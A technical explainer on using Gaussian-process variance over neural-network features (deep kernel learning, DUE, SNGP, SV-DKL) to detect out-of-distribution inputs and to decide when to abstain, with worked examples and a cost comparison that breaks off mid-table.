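# Gaussian-process variance on deep features: detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when to abstain

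## What the variance of a Gaussian process measures

Deep kernel learning (DKL) combines a neural network with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The GP predicts a label from that vector and gives the prediction a variance, which should be small near the training data and larger for inputs farther from it.

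People who build classifiers want such a number because it may help them detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, a picture of a shirt is OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits. The number may also help them detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to change the prediction, and withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

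### Confidence far from the data

The confidence of an ordinary neural classifier does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. The classifier's last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The largest probability serves as the confidence. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), who describe a DKL model named SNGP in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, explain that this confidence depends on how far the feature vector lies from the decision boundaries, where two classes tie, and not on how far it lies from the training data. An input that is far from every training example can therefore receive high confidence if it lies deep inside one class's region.

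For a large class of networks, high confidence far from the training data is close to unavoidable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays inside a single region, where every logit changes linearly with the factor. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others then keeps growing, so the probability of that class tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all logits by a constant, slows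 this increase but doesn't stop it.

The factor does not have to be large. Hein and colleagues scaled up random-noise images and searched for the smallest factor that produced 99.9 percent confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still had more than 95 percent confidence on at least 98.7 percent of them.

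The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. As an input's distance from the nearest training point grows, each of the K class probabilities approaches 1/K. The mean prediction of a GP with an RBF kernel is also such a weighted sum, and the GP also gives a variance.

### Kernels and the two kinds of uncertainty

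Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, define a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function, one for each possible input x. Before any data are observed, these values have mean zero by convention, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) and so encodes how similar the two inputs are.

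The usual choice is the RBF kernel, also known as the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The amplitude a sets how widely the function values spread, since the prior variance at every input is k(x, x) = a². The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Function values are almost perfectly correlated at inputs much closer together than ℓ, and almost uncorrelated at inputs several length scales apart.

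Observed labels also contain noise. The standard regression model is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian with variance s². *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about f(x) is epistemic. It comes from lack of data or knowledge, and further observations can reduce it. Uncertainty about ε is aleatoric. It comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of a digit-recognition network. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty because the network has learned nothing about how to treat it.

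### The posterior formulas

Suppose there are n training inputs with labels collected in a vector y. Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and c(x) for the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the observed labels gives a Gaussian for f(x) with this mean and variance:

m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x)

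The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels or, equivalently, a sum of n kernel bumps, one centered on each training input. It returns to zero far from all of these inputs.

The variance v(x) is the prior variance k(x, x), which is the uncertainty before training, minus a second term, which is the uncertainty that the observations remove. The second term is large when x has a high covariance with training inputs. Its inverse matrix corrects for redundancy, so that two training points side by side do not count as two independent pieces of evidence, and the noise variance s² reduces the weight of every observation. Predicting a noisy label rather than the function itself requires adding s² again, so the total variance is v(x) + s², where v(x) is epistemic and s² is aleatoric.

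In exact regression with a fixed kernel, the variance v(x) depends on the inputs but not on the labels y, as Rasmussen and Williams note. The labels can affect it indirectly when training fits the kernel to them, and in classification, where they enter approximate inference through the model's own predictions. In the exact case, if annotators give opposite labels to many near-identical inputs, the posterior variance there still falls with each new label, because each is one more observation. The disagreement has to be represented in the noise term or in the predicted class probabilities.

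v(x) also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of kernel, which Nemani and colleagues class as model-form uncertainty, a type of epistemic uncertainty. The formula takes the kernel as given, including the entire neural network it contains in DKL, so a wrong kernel gives a wrong variance without any visible sign of the error.

### A worked example with two training points

Suppose the features are one-dimensional, with training points at −1 and +1, an RBF kernel with a = 1 and ℓ = 1, and noise variance s² = 0.1. The kernel value between the training points is exp(−2), about 0.135. The matrix K + s²I therefore has 1.1 on the diagonal and about 0.135 off it.

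At x = 0, both kernel values are exp(−1/2), about 0.607. The second term of the variance is 2 × 0.368 / (1.1 + 0.135), about 0.60, so the variance is 0.40. At x = +1, the kernel values are 0.135 and 1, and the variance is 0.09. At x = 4, the kernel value for the nearer training point is only 0.011, and the variance is 0.9999.

If the two points have the labels −1 and +1, the GP's mean is 0.90 at the input +1 and 0.01 at 4, whereas a linear score through the origin would be four times as large at 4 as at +1. Swapping the labels or making them equal changes the mean but not the variances. Ten observations at +1 instead of one would cut the GP's variance there to about 0.01, because that variance measures epistemic uncertainty, but would leave the noise variance, the aleatoric part, at 0.1.

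More than a few length scales from the training data, the variance saturates at the prior variance a², here 1. At x = 6 it is below 1 by about one part in a hundred billion, and in the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks it rounds to exactly 1, as it does at 60 or 600. So the variance can distinguish inputs near the training data from distant ones, but it cannot rank two very distant inputs by how distant they are. If the length scale is short compared with the gaps between training points, the variance can also saturate at ordinary test inputs.

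The variance at an input depends on its distance from the training data measured in length scales. With ℓ = 3 and everything else unchanged, the variance at 4 drops from 0.9999 to 0.59, and the variance at 0, midway between the two training points, drops to 0.06. With ℓ = 0.3, the variance at the midpoint is 0.99997, so it appears as unfamiliar as an input far from the data. Rasmussen and Williams show a related effect by fitting data drawn from a GP with length scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When they imposed a length scale of 0.3 and refitted the other parameters, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly between data points. With a length scale of 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89. A poor length scale can therefore cause aleatoric uncertainty to be counted as epistemic, or the reverse.

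### Distance awareness

The property that makes GPs attractive here goes by the name of distance awareness. Liu and colleagues motivate it with a game against nature. The model picks predicted class probabilities, and nature picks the true ones. Nature is bound by the training data inside the domain they cover and is free to be hostile outside it. Under common scoring rules, including the log score, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss has a simple form:

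p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x in domain) + (1/K) · P(x outside domain)

The rule uses the learned prediction p_in inside the training domain and assigns equal probability to each of the K classes outside it. The paper acknowledges that this is conservative. If a classifier with a truck class is given a pickup truck from outside the domain, for example, assigning equal probabilities discards useful information. Applying the rule requires an estimate of whether x is in the domain, and the paper concludes that a model must be able to estimate how far x is from the training data.

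Formally, a model is distance aware if some summary of its predictive uncertainty, u(x), such as an entropy or a variance, satisfies u(x) = h(d(x)). The function h is monotonic, and d(x) is the mean distance from x to the training data under a metric that suits the data. An earlier version of the work, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), uses the mean squared distance instead. Both versions give a GP with an RBF kernel as the classic example of a distance-aware model.

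The two-point example satisfies neither.

| Input x | Mean distance | Mean squared distance | Distance to nearest point | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 3 | 0.9999 |

Every point between −1 and +1 has a mean distance of exactly 1 from the two training points, because a step towards one is an equal step away from the other. The variance over that interval ranges from 0.09 to 0.40, so it cannot be a function of the mean distance. Mean squared distance is a worse measure, since it is smaller at the midpoint than at the training points themselves. For any set of points, it equals the squared distance to their centre plus a constant, so a model that met the 2020 definition would base its uncertainty on distance from the centre of the data. If the data formed a ring,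 the model would be least uncertain in the empty middle.

The fault lies with the definition, and the GP's behaviour is the more useful of the two. What the variance tracks is local coverage: how much training data lies within a length scale or so of x. The distance to the nearest training point, r, comes much closer to capturing this, and it bounds the variance from both sides:

a² − (n a⁴ / s²) exp(−r² / ℓ²) ≤ v(x) ≤ a² − a⁴ exp(−r² / ℓ²) / (a² + s²)

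The lower bound guarantees a high variance when every training point is far away, and the upper bound guarantees some reduction when even one is near. Between the bounds, the variance depends on the number and arrangement of neighbours. In the table, the inputs 0 and 2 are equally far from their nearest training point, but the variance is 0.40 at 0, which has two neighbours at that distance, and 0.66 at 2, which has one.

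GPs are still loosely described as distance-aware. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026), for example, attributes their ability to detect OOD samples to this property. The description is correct for inputs far from all the training data, but it does not imply that the variance is a calibrated measure of distance.

### Why features and not pixels

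Nothing so far requires a neural network, but an RBF kernel applied directly to image pixels gives poor results. If a photograph of a dog is shifted by a few pixels, its pixel-by-pixel distance from the original can exceed its distance from a photograph of something else. The shifted photograph then counts as unfamiliar. A longer length scale does not help, because it makes unrelated images count as familiar too.

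*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) attributes the limitation to the kernels, since most popular ones can adjust how much they smooth but cannot learn a representation of the data. Even a separate length scale for each pixel only makes some pixels count for less than others, and cannot express that a certain arrangement of pixels is an ear. Liu and colleagues add that standard kernels cannot adapt to the simpler structure that usually underlies high-dimensional data, so GPs on raw inputs generalize badly.

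DKL therefore computes the kernel on features, as k(g(x), g(x′)), where g is the network without its output layer. Every formula above still holds with g(x) in place of x. Using features is conventional in OOD detection. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, observe that most OOD detectors added to a finished network work on features from its second-to-last layer, and *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes distance between features as an effective basis for detection.

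The drawback is that the variance now measures coverage in feature space. In the example, an OOD image whose feature vector lands at +1 gets a variance of 0.09, whatever the image shows. One source of lost information, according to Hassan and colleagues, is the averaging step that produces these features, which discards how strongly activations vary across the image and how high they peak. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, clearly different inputs get nearly the same feature vector.

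Pearce and colleagues ran diagnostic experiments on why softmax confidence misses OOD images in common benchmarks. They found that overlap between training and OOD data in the final-layer features contributed more to these misses than extrapolation, the failure that the theorem on ReLU networks describes. A GP on the features directly addresses extrapolation but can't fix overlap, so the feature extractor deserves at least as much scrutiny as the GP. They also found less overlap in networks pre-trained on other data.

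### Terms for judging an uncertainty score

The standard measure for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Softmax confidence does better on this measure than theory suggests it should. Pearce and colleagues report that its AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

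AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a system actually uses. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and obtained an AUROC of 0.85 from its confidence. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78 percent of the house numbers. The 78 percent is the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate, which many papers report alongside the AUROC.

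Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence or uncertainty score passes a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 5 percent. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if wrong answers tend to have worse scores than correct ones.

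The best score for out-of-distribution detection can differ from the best score for selective prediction. Where two classes overlap in a densely sampled region, the model will make many mistakes even though the posterior variance is low, so a rule that abstains only when variance is high would accept those inputs.

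## Fitting the Gaussian process to a network's features

A deep kernel is an ordinary kernel, called the base kernel, applied to the outputs of the feature extractor g. With the RBF kernel as the base, this gives

k(g(x), g(x′)) = a² exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

This is a valid covariance for any network g, because g only determines the points in feature space where the GP is evaluated. In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) treat the deep kernel as a drop-in replacement for a standard one. The practical difference is that an RBF kernel on raw inputs has only an amplitude and a length scale to fit, while a deep kernel also has all the network's weights, often millions of them.

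The same paper tries a spectral mixture kernel as the base. This kernel is a sum of Gaussians multiplied by cosines, so it can represent repeating patterns, and it usually matched or beat the RBF kernel on the paper's regression benchmarks. However, it can treat an input one full period away from the training data as similar to that data, which is a drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The RBF kernel falls steadily with distance, and most later models built for uncertainty use it.

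### From deep belief nets to SV-DKL

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, trace the idea of fitting a GP to a network's features back to Hinton and Salakhutdinov, who trained a deep belief network (a stack of layers that learns from unlabelled data), put a GP on top and then used labels to fine-tune the weights. Calandra and colleagues later used an ordinary feedforward network instead and showed that the combination could learn functions with sharp jumps, which a GP with an RBF kernel on raw inputs smooths over. Both models could handle at most a few thousand training points.

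The 2015 paper by Wilson and colleagues gave the approach its current name, deep kernel learning, and removed that limit with an approximation whose computation grows linearly with the number of training points. On Kin40k, a regression dataset with 40,000 examples, the root-mean-square error was 0.34 for a GP with an RBF kernel on the raw inputs, 0.11 for the neural network alone, and 0.05 for the deep kernel with an RBF base. The method handled only regression with a single output. In *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016) extended it to classification and to training on small batches of data. They trained their model, SV-DKL, on 5.9 million flight records.

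These papers judged their models mainly by prediction error. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* that most early DKL work measured accuracy or robustness to adversarial inputs. A low error on test data from the training distribution is no evidence that the variance rises on other data.

### Joint training, pretraining and frozen features

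Joint training fits the network weights, the kernel's amplitude and length scale, and the noise variance all at once. The objective is the log marginal likelihood, which for regression is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards kernels under which the observed labels are plausible, and the second penalizes kernels that allow many different functions. K depends on the weights through the feature vectors, so we can compute the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights by backpropagating through K and the features.

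The gradient with respect to a single kernel value shows how the labels shape the feature space. Write eᵢ for the residual at training input i, the difference between its label and the GP's mean. The derivative of log p(y) with respect to Kᵢⱼ is

½ (eᵢeⱼ / s⁴ − [(K + s²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ)

The residual term pushes two inputs closer together in feature space if the GP's mean is above both labels or below both, and farther apart if it is above one and below the other. The labels therefore also affect the variance through the features. The objective can also overfit, which can damage the variance.

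Researchers often train the network alone before training it jointly with the GP. For SV-DKL, Wilson and colleagues first trained a classifier with a softmax output, then fitted the GP to its top-level features, and finally trained everything together. Bradshaw and colleagues could not train their model, GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 from random weights when its feature extractor was a 40-layer DenseNet, so they trained with a softmax output for 225 or 300 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching to the GP. With a smaller convolutional network, they could train on the same dataset from scratch, and the error was 22.3 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for the same network without a GP.

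Later results suggest that the need for pretraining came from the training setup. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained GPDNN and SV-DKL from scratch on CIFAR-10, using a different network and standard training parameters, and reached accuracies of 95.6 and 95.7 percent.

The simplest option is to train a network in the usual way, freeze it and fit only the GP. Fitting then adjusts only a few kernel parameters and cannot distort the feature space. If the original softmax layer still makes the predictions, accuracy does not change, and the GP only supplies a variance. The drawback is that any overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the feature space remains.

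### Why exact inference costs n³

Exact inference requires solving linear systems with the n × n matrix K + s²I, and training also requires its log determinant. The standard method is a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The decomposition takes time that grows as n³ and memory that grows as n². Each prediction then takes on the order of n operations for the mean and n² for the variance.

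For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 gigabytes in single precision. Decomposing it takes about 40 trillion operations. Current hardware can do that once, so an exact GP on frozen features is possible at this scale. Training the network and the GP jointly would require repeating the decomposition, because every weight update changes the features and therefore the matrix. A typical run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 images has about 78,000 updates. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the matrix alone would take more than 6 terabytes.

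Two other obstacles would remain on faster hardware. The log marginal likelihood does not split into a sum over training examples, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient of such a sum from a small batch, does not apply. The posterior also has no closed form for classification with a softmax output. A practical method therefore has to approximate both the matrix and the posterior.

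### Inducing points

One approach summarizes the training set with M inducing points z₁, …, z_M, where M is much smaller than n. In DKL these points usually lie in feature space, so each is a vector with as many entries as g(x) and need not correspond to any real input. The vector u contains the GP values at these points. Its prior is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_z, the M × M matrix of kernel values between inducing points.

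The method then approximates the posterior for u by a Gaussian q(u) with mean μ and covariance S, both of which training adjusts. In classification, each class has its own GP and therefore its own μ and S. To predict at a new input x, let c_z(x) be the vector of kernel values between g(x) and the inducing points, and let b(x) = K_z⁻¹c_z(x). The approximate posterior at x has

mean: b(x)ᵀμ

variance: a² − c_z(x)ᵀK_z⁻¹c_z(x) + b(x)ᵀS b(x)

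The subtracted term is the variance that would disappear if the function's values at the inducing points, u, were known exactly. The last term adds back the variance due to the remaining uncertainty about u. Two limiting cases are useful for checking an implementation. If x is many length scales from every inducing point, both terms vanish and the variance is a². If the data provide no information about u, then S equals the prior covariance K_z, the two terms cancel, and the variance is again a².

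Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

ELBO = Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The sum measures how well the approximate posterior predicts each training label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(u) has moved from the prior p(u), and it penalizes any move unless a better fit to the labels outweighs the penalty. Because the data term is a sum over examples, training can estimate it from a small batch by multiplying the batch's sum by n divided by the batch size. The expectation has a closed form with Gaussian noise, and with a softmax output it can be estimated from a few random samples of f(xᵢ). Gradient steps update the inducing points, μ, S, the kernel parameters and the network weights together.

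This reduces the computation needed for a pass through the data from n³ to M²n. In regression, the approximation is exact if there is an inducing point at every training point.

With too few inducing points, the variance can be wrong even at the training data. In the earlier example, the two training points are at −1 and +1, and a = 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.1 are held fixed. If only one inducing point is allowed and both labels are 1, the ELBO is highest with the inducing point at 0. The approximate variance is then 0.12 at 0 and 0.68 at each training point, while the exact values are 0.40 and 0.09, so the empty gap wrongly appears more familiar than the data. If the labels are −1 and +1, the ELBO is highest with the inducing point near one of the training points, about 1.2 from 0. The variance is then 0.13 at that training point and 0.99 at the other, which is almost the same as for an input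 with no data around it. Placing inducing points at both −1 and +1 gives the exact values.

An inducing-point model measures how close an input is to the inducing points, which approximates closeness to the training data only if the inducing points cover that data well.

### Training DUE

Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), a model by van Amersfoort and colleagues, has the simplest training procedure of the inducing-point models. For CIFAR-10, they remove the final linear layer from a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, and place the GP directly on the remaining 640 features.

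1. Pass 1,000 random training images through the untrained network.
2. Group the resulting feature vectors into M clusters with the k-means algorithm, and use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points.
3. Set the initial length scale to the mean distance between pairs of these 1,000 feature vectors.
4. For each batch, rescale the network's weights by spectral normalization (a constraint meant to keep distances between features meaningful), compute the ELBO, and update all parameters with the same learning rate.

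The initial length scale matters because distances between vectors with 640 entries can be large. If ℓ equals the distance between two inputs, their kernel value is exp(−½), about 0.61 of the maximum. If ℓ were a tenth of that distance, the kernel value would be exp(−50), or about 10⁻²². Almost every pair of inputs would look unrelated, and the gradient that could correct ℓ would be close to zero.

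DUE requires no pretraining and keeps the Wide ResNet's settings, including its learning rate and dropout. At prediction time, it draws 32 samples of the class scores from the GP posterior and averages the softmax probabilities. Only the output layer is sampled, so each prediction still requires just one pass through the network.

DUE uses 10 inducing points on CIFAR-10. The paper reports that it is 3 percent slower than a softmax output, although the times given for one epoch (107 seconds and 103 seconds) imply about 4 percent. Raising the number of inducing points from 10 to 1,000 left accuracy at about 95.5 percent and barely changed the log-likelihood on test images.

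Ten inducing points can be enough for CIFAR-10 because a classifier tends to gather each class into a cluster, and the dataset has ten classes. But the comparison with larger numbers of points measured only accuracy and likelihood on ordinary test images. As the same paper notes elsewhere, test likelihood cannot reveal poor uncertainty on OOD data, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten points are enough for OOD detection. If a class forms a wide or divided cluster, a single inducing point may represent it as badly as in the two-point example. For regression, where there are no classes to form clusters, the paper uses more points relative to the data, such as 100 for a medical dataset of about 750 people.

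### Fewer features or a grid

GPDNN uses the same kind of inducing points as DUE but gives the GP far fewer features. Bradshaw and colleagues added a layer that reduced the DenseNet's output to 25 features, and they used 80 inducing points. DUE omits this layer because, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues, reducing the features to so few dimensions increases the risk that different inputs map to the same point.

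GPDNN also replaces the softmax with robustmax, which gives a fixed high probability, such as 0.999, to the class whose GP value is highest and divides the remainder equally among the other classes. The uncertainty then comes from not knowing which value is highest. Far from the data, all the GPs return to the same prior, so each class is equally likely to have the highest value and the averaged prediction is uniform.

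SV-DKL puts its inducing points on a regular grid and interpolates the function value at an input from the values at nearby grid points. In matrix form, this is f = Bu, where u holds the grid values and most entries of B are zero. The regular spacing also gives the kernel matrix a repeating structure that speeds up the algebra. With M inducing points on a d-dimensional grid, drawing a sample takes on the order of M^(1+1/d) operations, while Wilson and colleagues give M³ for earlier variational methods.

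A full grid is impractical in many dimensions, since 10 points along each of 25 axes would make 10²⁵ points. In its smaller regression experiments, the 2015 version of DKL avoided this problem by ending its networks in a layer of only two features. SV-DKL instead applies a separate GP to each feature, or to a small group of features, and mixes their outputs with a learned matrix to obtain the class scores. The image and flight experiments used one feature, and so one GP, for each class.

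Because SV-DKL fits a separate GP to each feature, it can detect an unusual value of a single feature but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose the training data have feature vectors near (0, 0) and (5, 5), and a new input has the vector (0, 5). A GP on the whole vector gives this input a high variance if the length scale is around 1. With one GP per feature, both the 0 and the 5 are familiar values, so both variances are low, and mixing the GPs' outputs cannot reveal that the combination is new. GPDNN and DUE apply each GP to all features at once, so they can detect both kinds of unusual input. SV-DKL also took about twice as long to train as DUE in the comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues.

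### Random Fourier features and the Laplace approximation

SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, approximates the kernel instead of summarizing the data. It adds a fixed layer of D random cosine functions after the feature extractor:

φ(x) = √(2a²/D) cos(W g(x) + b)

The entries of W come from a standard Gaussian, those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π, and neither changes during training. The inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates the RBF kernel. Averaging over the random phase b leaves only the cosine of the difference between the two angles, and averaging that over W gives exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2). Dividing g(x) by ℓ gives the kernel a length scale of ℓ instead of 1.

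Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024 for images. At that size, the approximate kernel between two very distant inputs fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03a². In their one-dimensional test, the approximation followed the exact GP apart from some periodic ripples.

The GP is now a linear model. The score for class k is φ(x)ᵀβₖ, where βₖ is a vector of D weights. Its prior is Gaussian with mean zero and precision τ, meaning that each weight has prior variance 1/τ. (The journal paper calls τ the prior variance but also uses it where the precision belongs. Here it is always the precision.)

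Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of τ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. The loss depends only on the mean prediction, so the variance does not affect training, and SNGP never maximizes a marginal likelihood.

The variance comes from a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The precision matrix of this Gaussian is the curvature of the loss at that point:

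Λₖ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for training input i. SNGP starts from τI at the beginning of the last epoch, adds the contribution of each batch, and inverts the finished matrix once. The variance for a new input is then

vₖ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Λₖ⁻¹ φ(x)

In principle, the feature extractor should stay frozen during the last epoch, because otherwise the features from early batches come from a slightly different network. Liu and colleagues found that leaving it unfrozen made no significant difference, probably because the features have nearly stopped changing by then.

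With many classes, a separate matrix for each takes a lot of computation, so the journal version uses a single matrix with the weight p(1 − p) computed from the most probable class. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on the covariances of the individual classes, not an upper bound as the paper states, because the most probable class always has the largest p(1 − p), which makes the precision larger and the variance smaller.

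The other variation replaces the sum over the last epoch with a moving average over batches. Liu and colleagues used it in the 2020 version with a discount factor of 0.999, and the journal version uses it for ImageNet. The update as written converges to the average batch sum, although both papers give its limit as the sum over the whole training set. The average batch sum is smaller by a factor of n divided by the batch size, so the variance is correspondingly larger where the data dominate the prior. The journal version tunes the amplitude a on held-out data, which can compensate for much of the difference in scale.

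### Variance that shrinks everywhere

With finitely many random features, the variance can shrink as training data are added, even where there is no data. The simplest example is a straight line through the origin. More data determine its slope more precisely, and the slope fixes the line's value at every input. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the labels have noise variance 0.1, and the prior on the slope is very wide. The variance of the estimated line at x = 10 is then about 30/n, where n is the number of training points. This is 0.03 with 1,000 points and 0.00003 with a million.

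SNGP has 1,024 weights per class, whereas the line has one. Once the training inputs vary enough to determine all the weights, more data reduce the variance at every input. The journal paper notes that the Laplace approximation becomes exact as data accumulate because the model has finite dimension. But the finite dimension also makes the posterior contract to a single function, even in regions with no training inputs.

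An exact GP with an RBF kernel is far more resistant. With a = 1 and s² = 0.1, the earlier lower bound still guarantees a variance above 0.999 at an input five length scales from the nearest of a million training points. At three length scales, with the same number of points, the bound is uninformative.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the SNGP and DUE approximations on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the middle of the data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide. With a million points from the same distribution, it was as narrow as in the regions with data. DUE's uncertainty outside the data was similar for both sizes. SNGP used the full sum for its precision matrix in this test. The moving average should behave differently, since its limit does not grow with the size of the training set.

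The evidence on inducing points from toy problems is mixed. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of regression and found that an inducing-point GP failed to return to its prior in the gap and at both ends of the data, where its predictions depended on the locations of the inducing points. They add that a more modern version might not have this problem. The variance formula guarantees a return to the prior far from all inducing points, so the likely causes are the placement of the points, a long length scale or incomplete training. Each group's comparison favoured its own method and used a single simple function.

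The shrinking variance matters less for OOD detection than the plots suggest. Once the data term dominates the precision matrix, doubling the data roughly halves the variance everywhere. The ranking of inputs and the ratio between the variance in the gap and the variance near the data stay about the same, even if both variances look like zero on a plot. Detection by ranking can therefore still work if the threshold is reset after retraining. Methods that use the absolute size of the variance to lower a prediction's confidence lose their effect as the variance approaches zero.

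### Confident training points count for less

The factor p(1 − p) in the precision matrix weights each training point according to the model's prediction. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5. It is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99, where it equals 0.0099, and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999.

When a classifier is confident and correct, raising the score from 5 to 6 barely changes the probability of the label, so the label carries little information about the exact score. In effect, the Laplace approximation treats each label as a measurement of the score with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This variance is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99. For an exact kernel with prior variance 1 and a single training point, the variance at that point would fall to 0.80 when p = 0.5, but only to 0.99 when p = 0.99.

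Large datasets partly make up for this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and if the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, together they add as much to the precision matrix as about 200 images at 0.5. But modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If most probabilities are above 0.999, the precision matrix stays closer to its prior value, and the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs weakens. Training for longer can raise the variance on the same training data, because SNGP's variance depends on both how much data lies nearby and how confidently the model classifies it.

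Inducing-point classifiers with a softmax output have a similar weighting because the same likelihood determines S. Their weight is p(1 − p) averaged over the GP's remaining uncertainty about the score, so it falls slightly more slowly.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that SNGP approximates a GP poorly. They say their goal is a simple baseline that makes an existing network distance aware with few changes to its training, not an approximation of the exact posterior. They also argue that variational GPs need too much computation for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet with its 1,000, while SNGP scales to them easily. This reasonably answers the objection about inexactness but doesn't settle the question of shrinkage, because distance awareness requires the uncertainty to stay higher away from the data. Users of SNGP should check that it does so on their own dataset.

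### Costs and what each method preserves

SNGP takes little compute to train, but it predicts more slowly than a plain network. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured 6.25 milliseconds per image for SNGP, 3.91 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks. The GP layer without spectral normalization took 5.58 milliseconds. The table compares the methods, where n is the number of training points, M the number of inducing points and D the number of random features.

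| Method | Main cost | Training | Variance away from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | n³ time and n² memory for each update of the features | Whole dataset at once; closed form for regression only | Returns to a², and stays close to it with large n if the data are several length scales away |
| Free inducing points (GPDNN, DUE) | M²n per pass through the data | ELBO on small batches; DUE needs no pretraining | Returns to a² far from the inducing points, whatever the size of n; unreliable if they cover the data badly |
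| Inducing points on a grid (SV-DKL) | M^(1+1/d) per sample on a d-dimensional grid | ELBO on small batches, originally after softmax pretraining | High for unusual values of single features; can miss unusual combinations |
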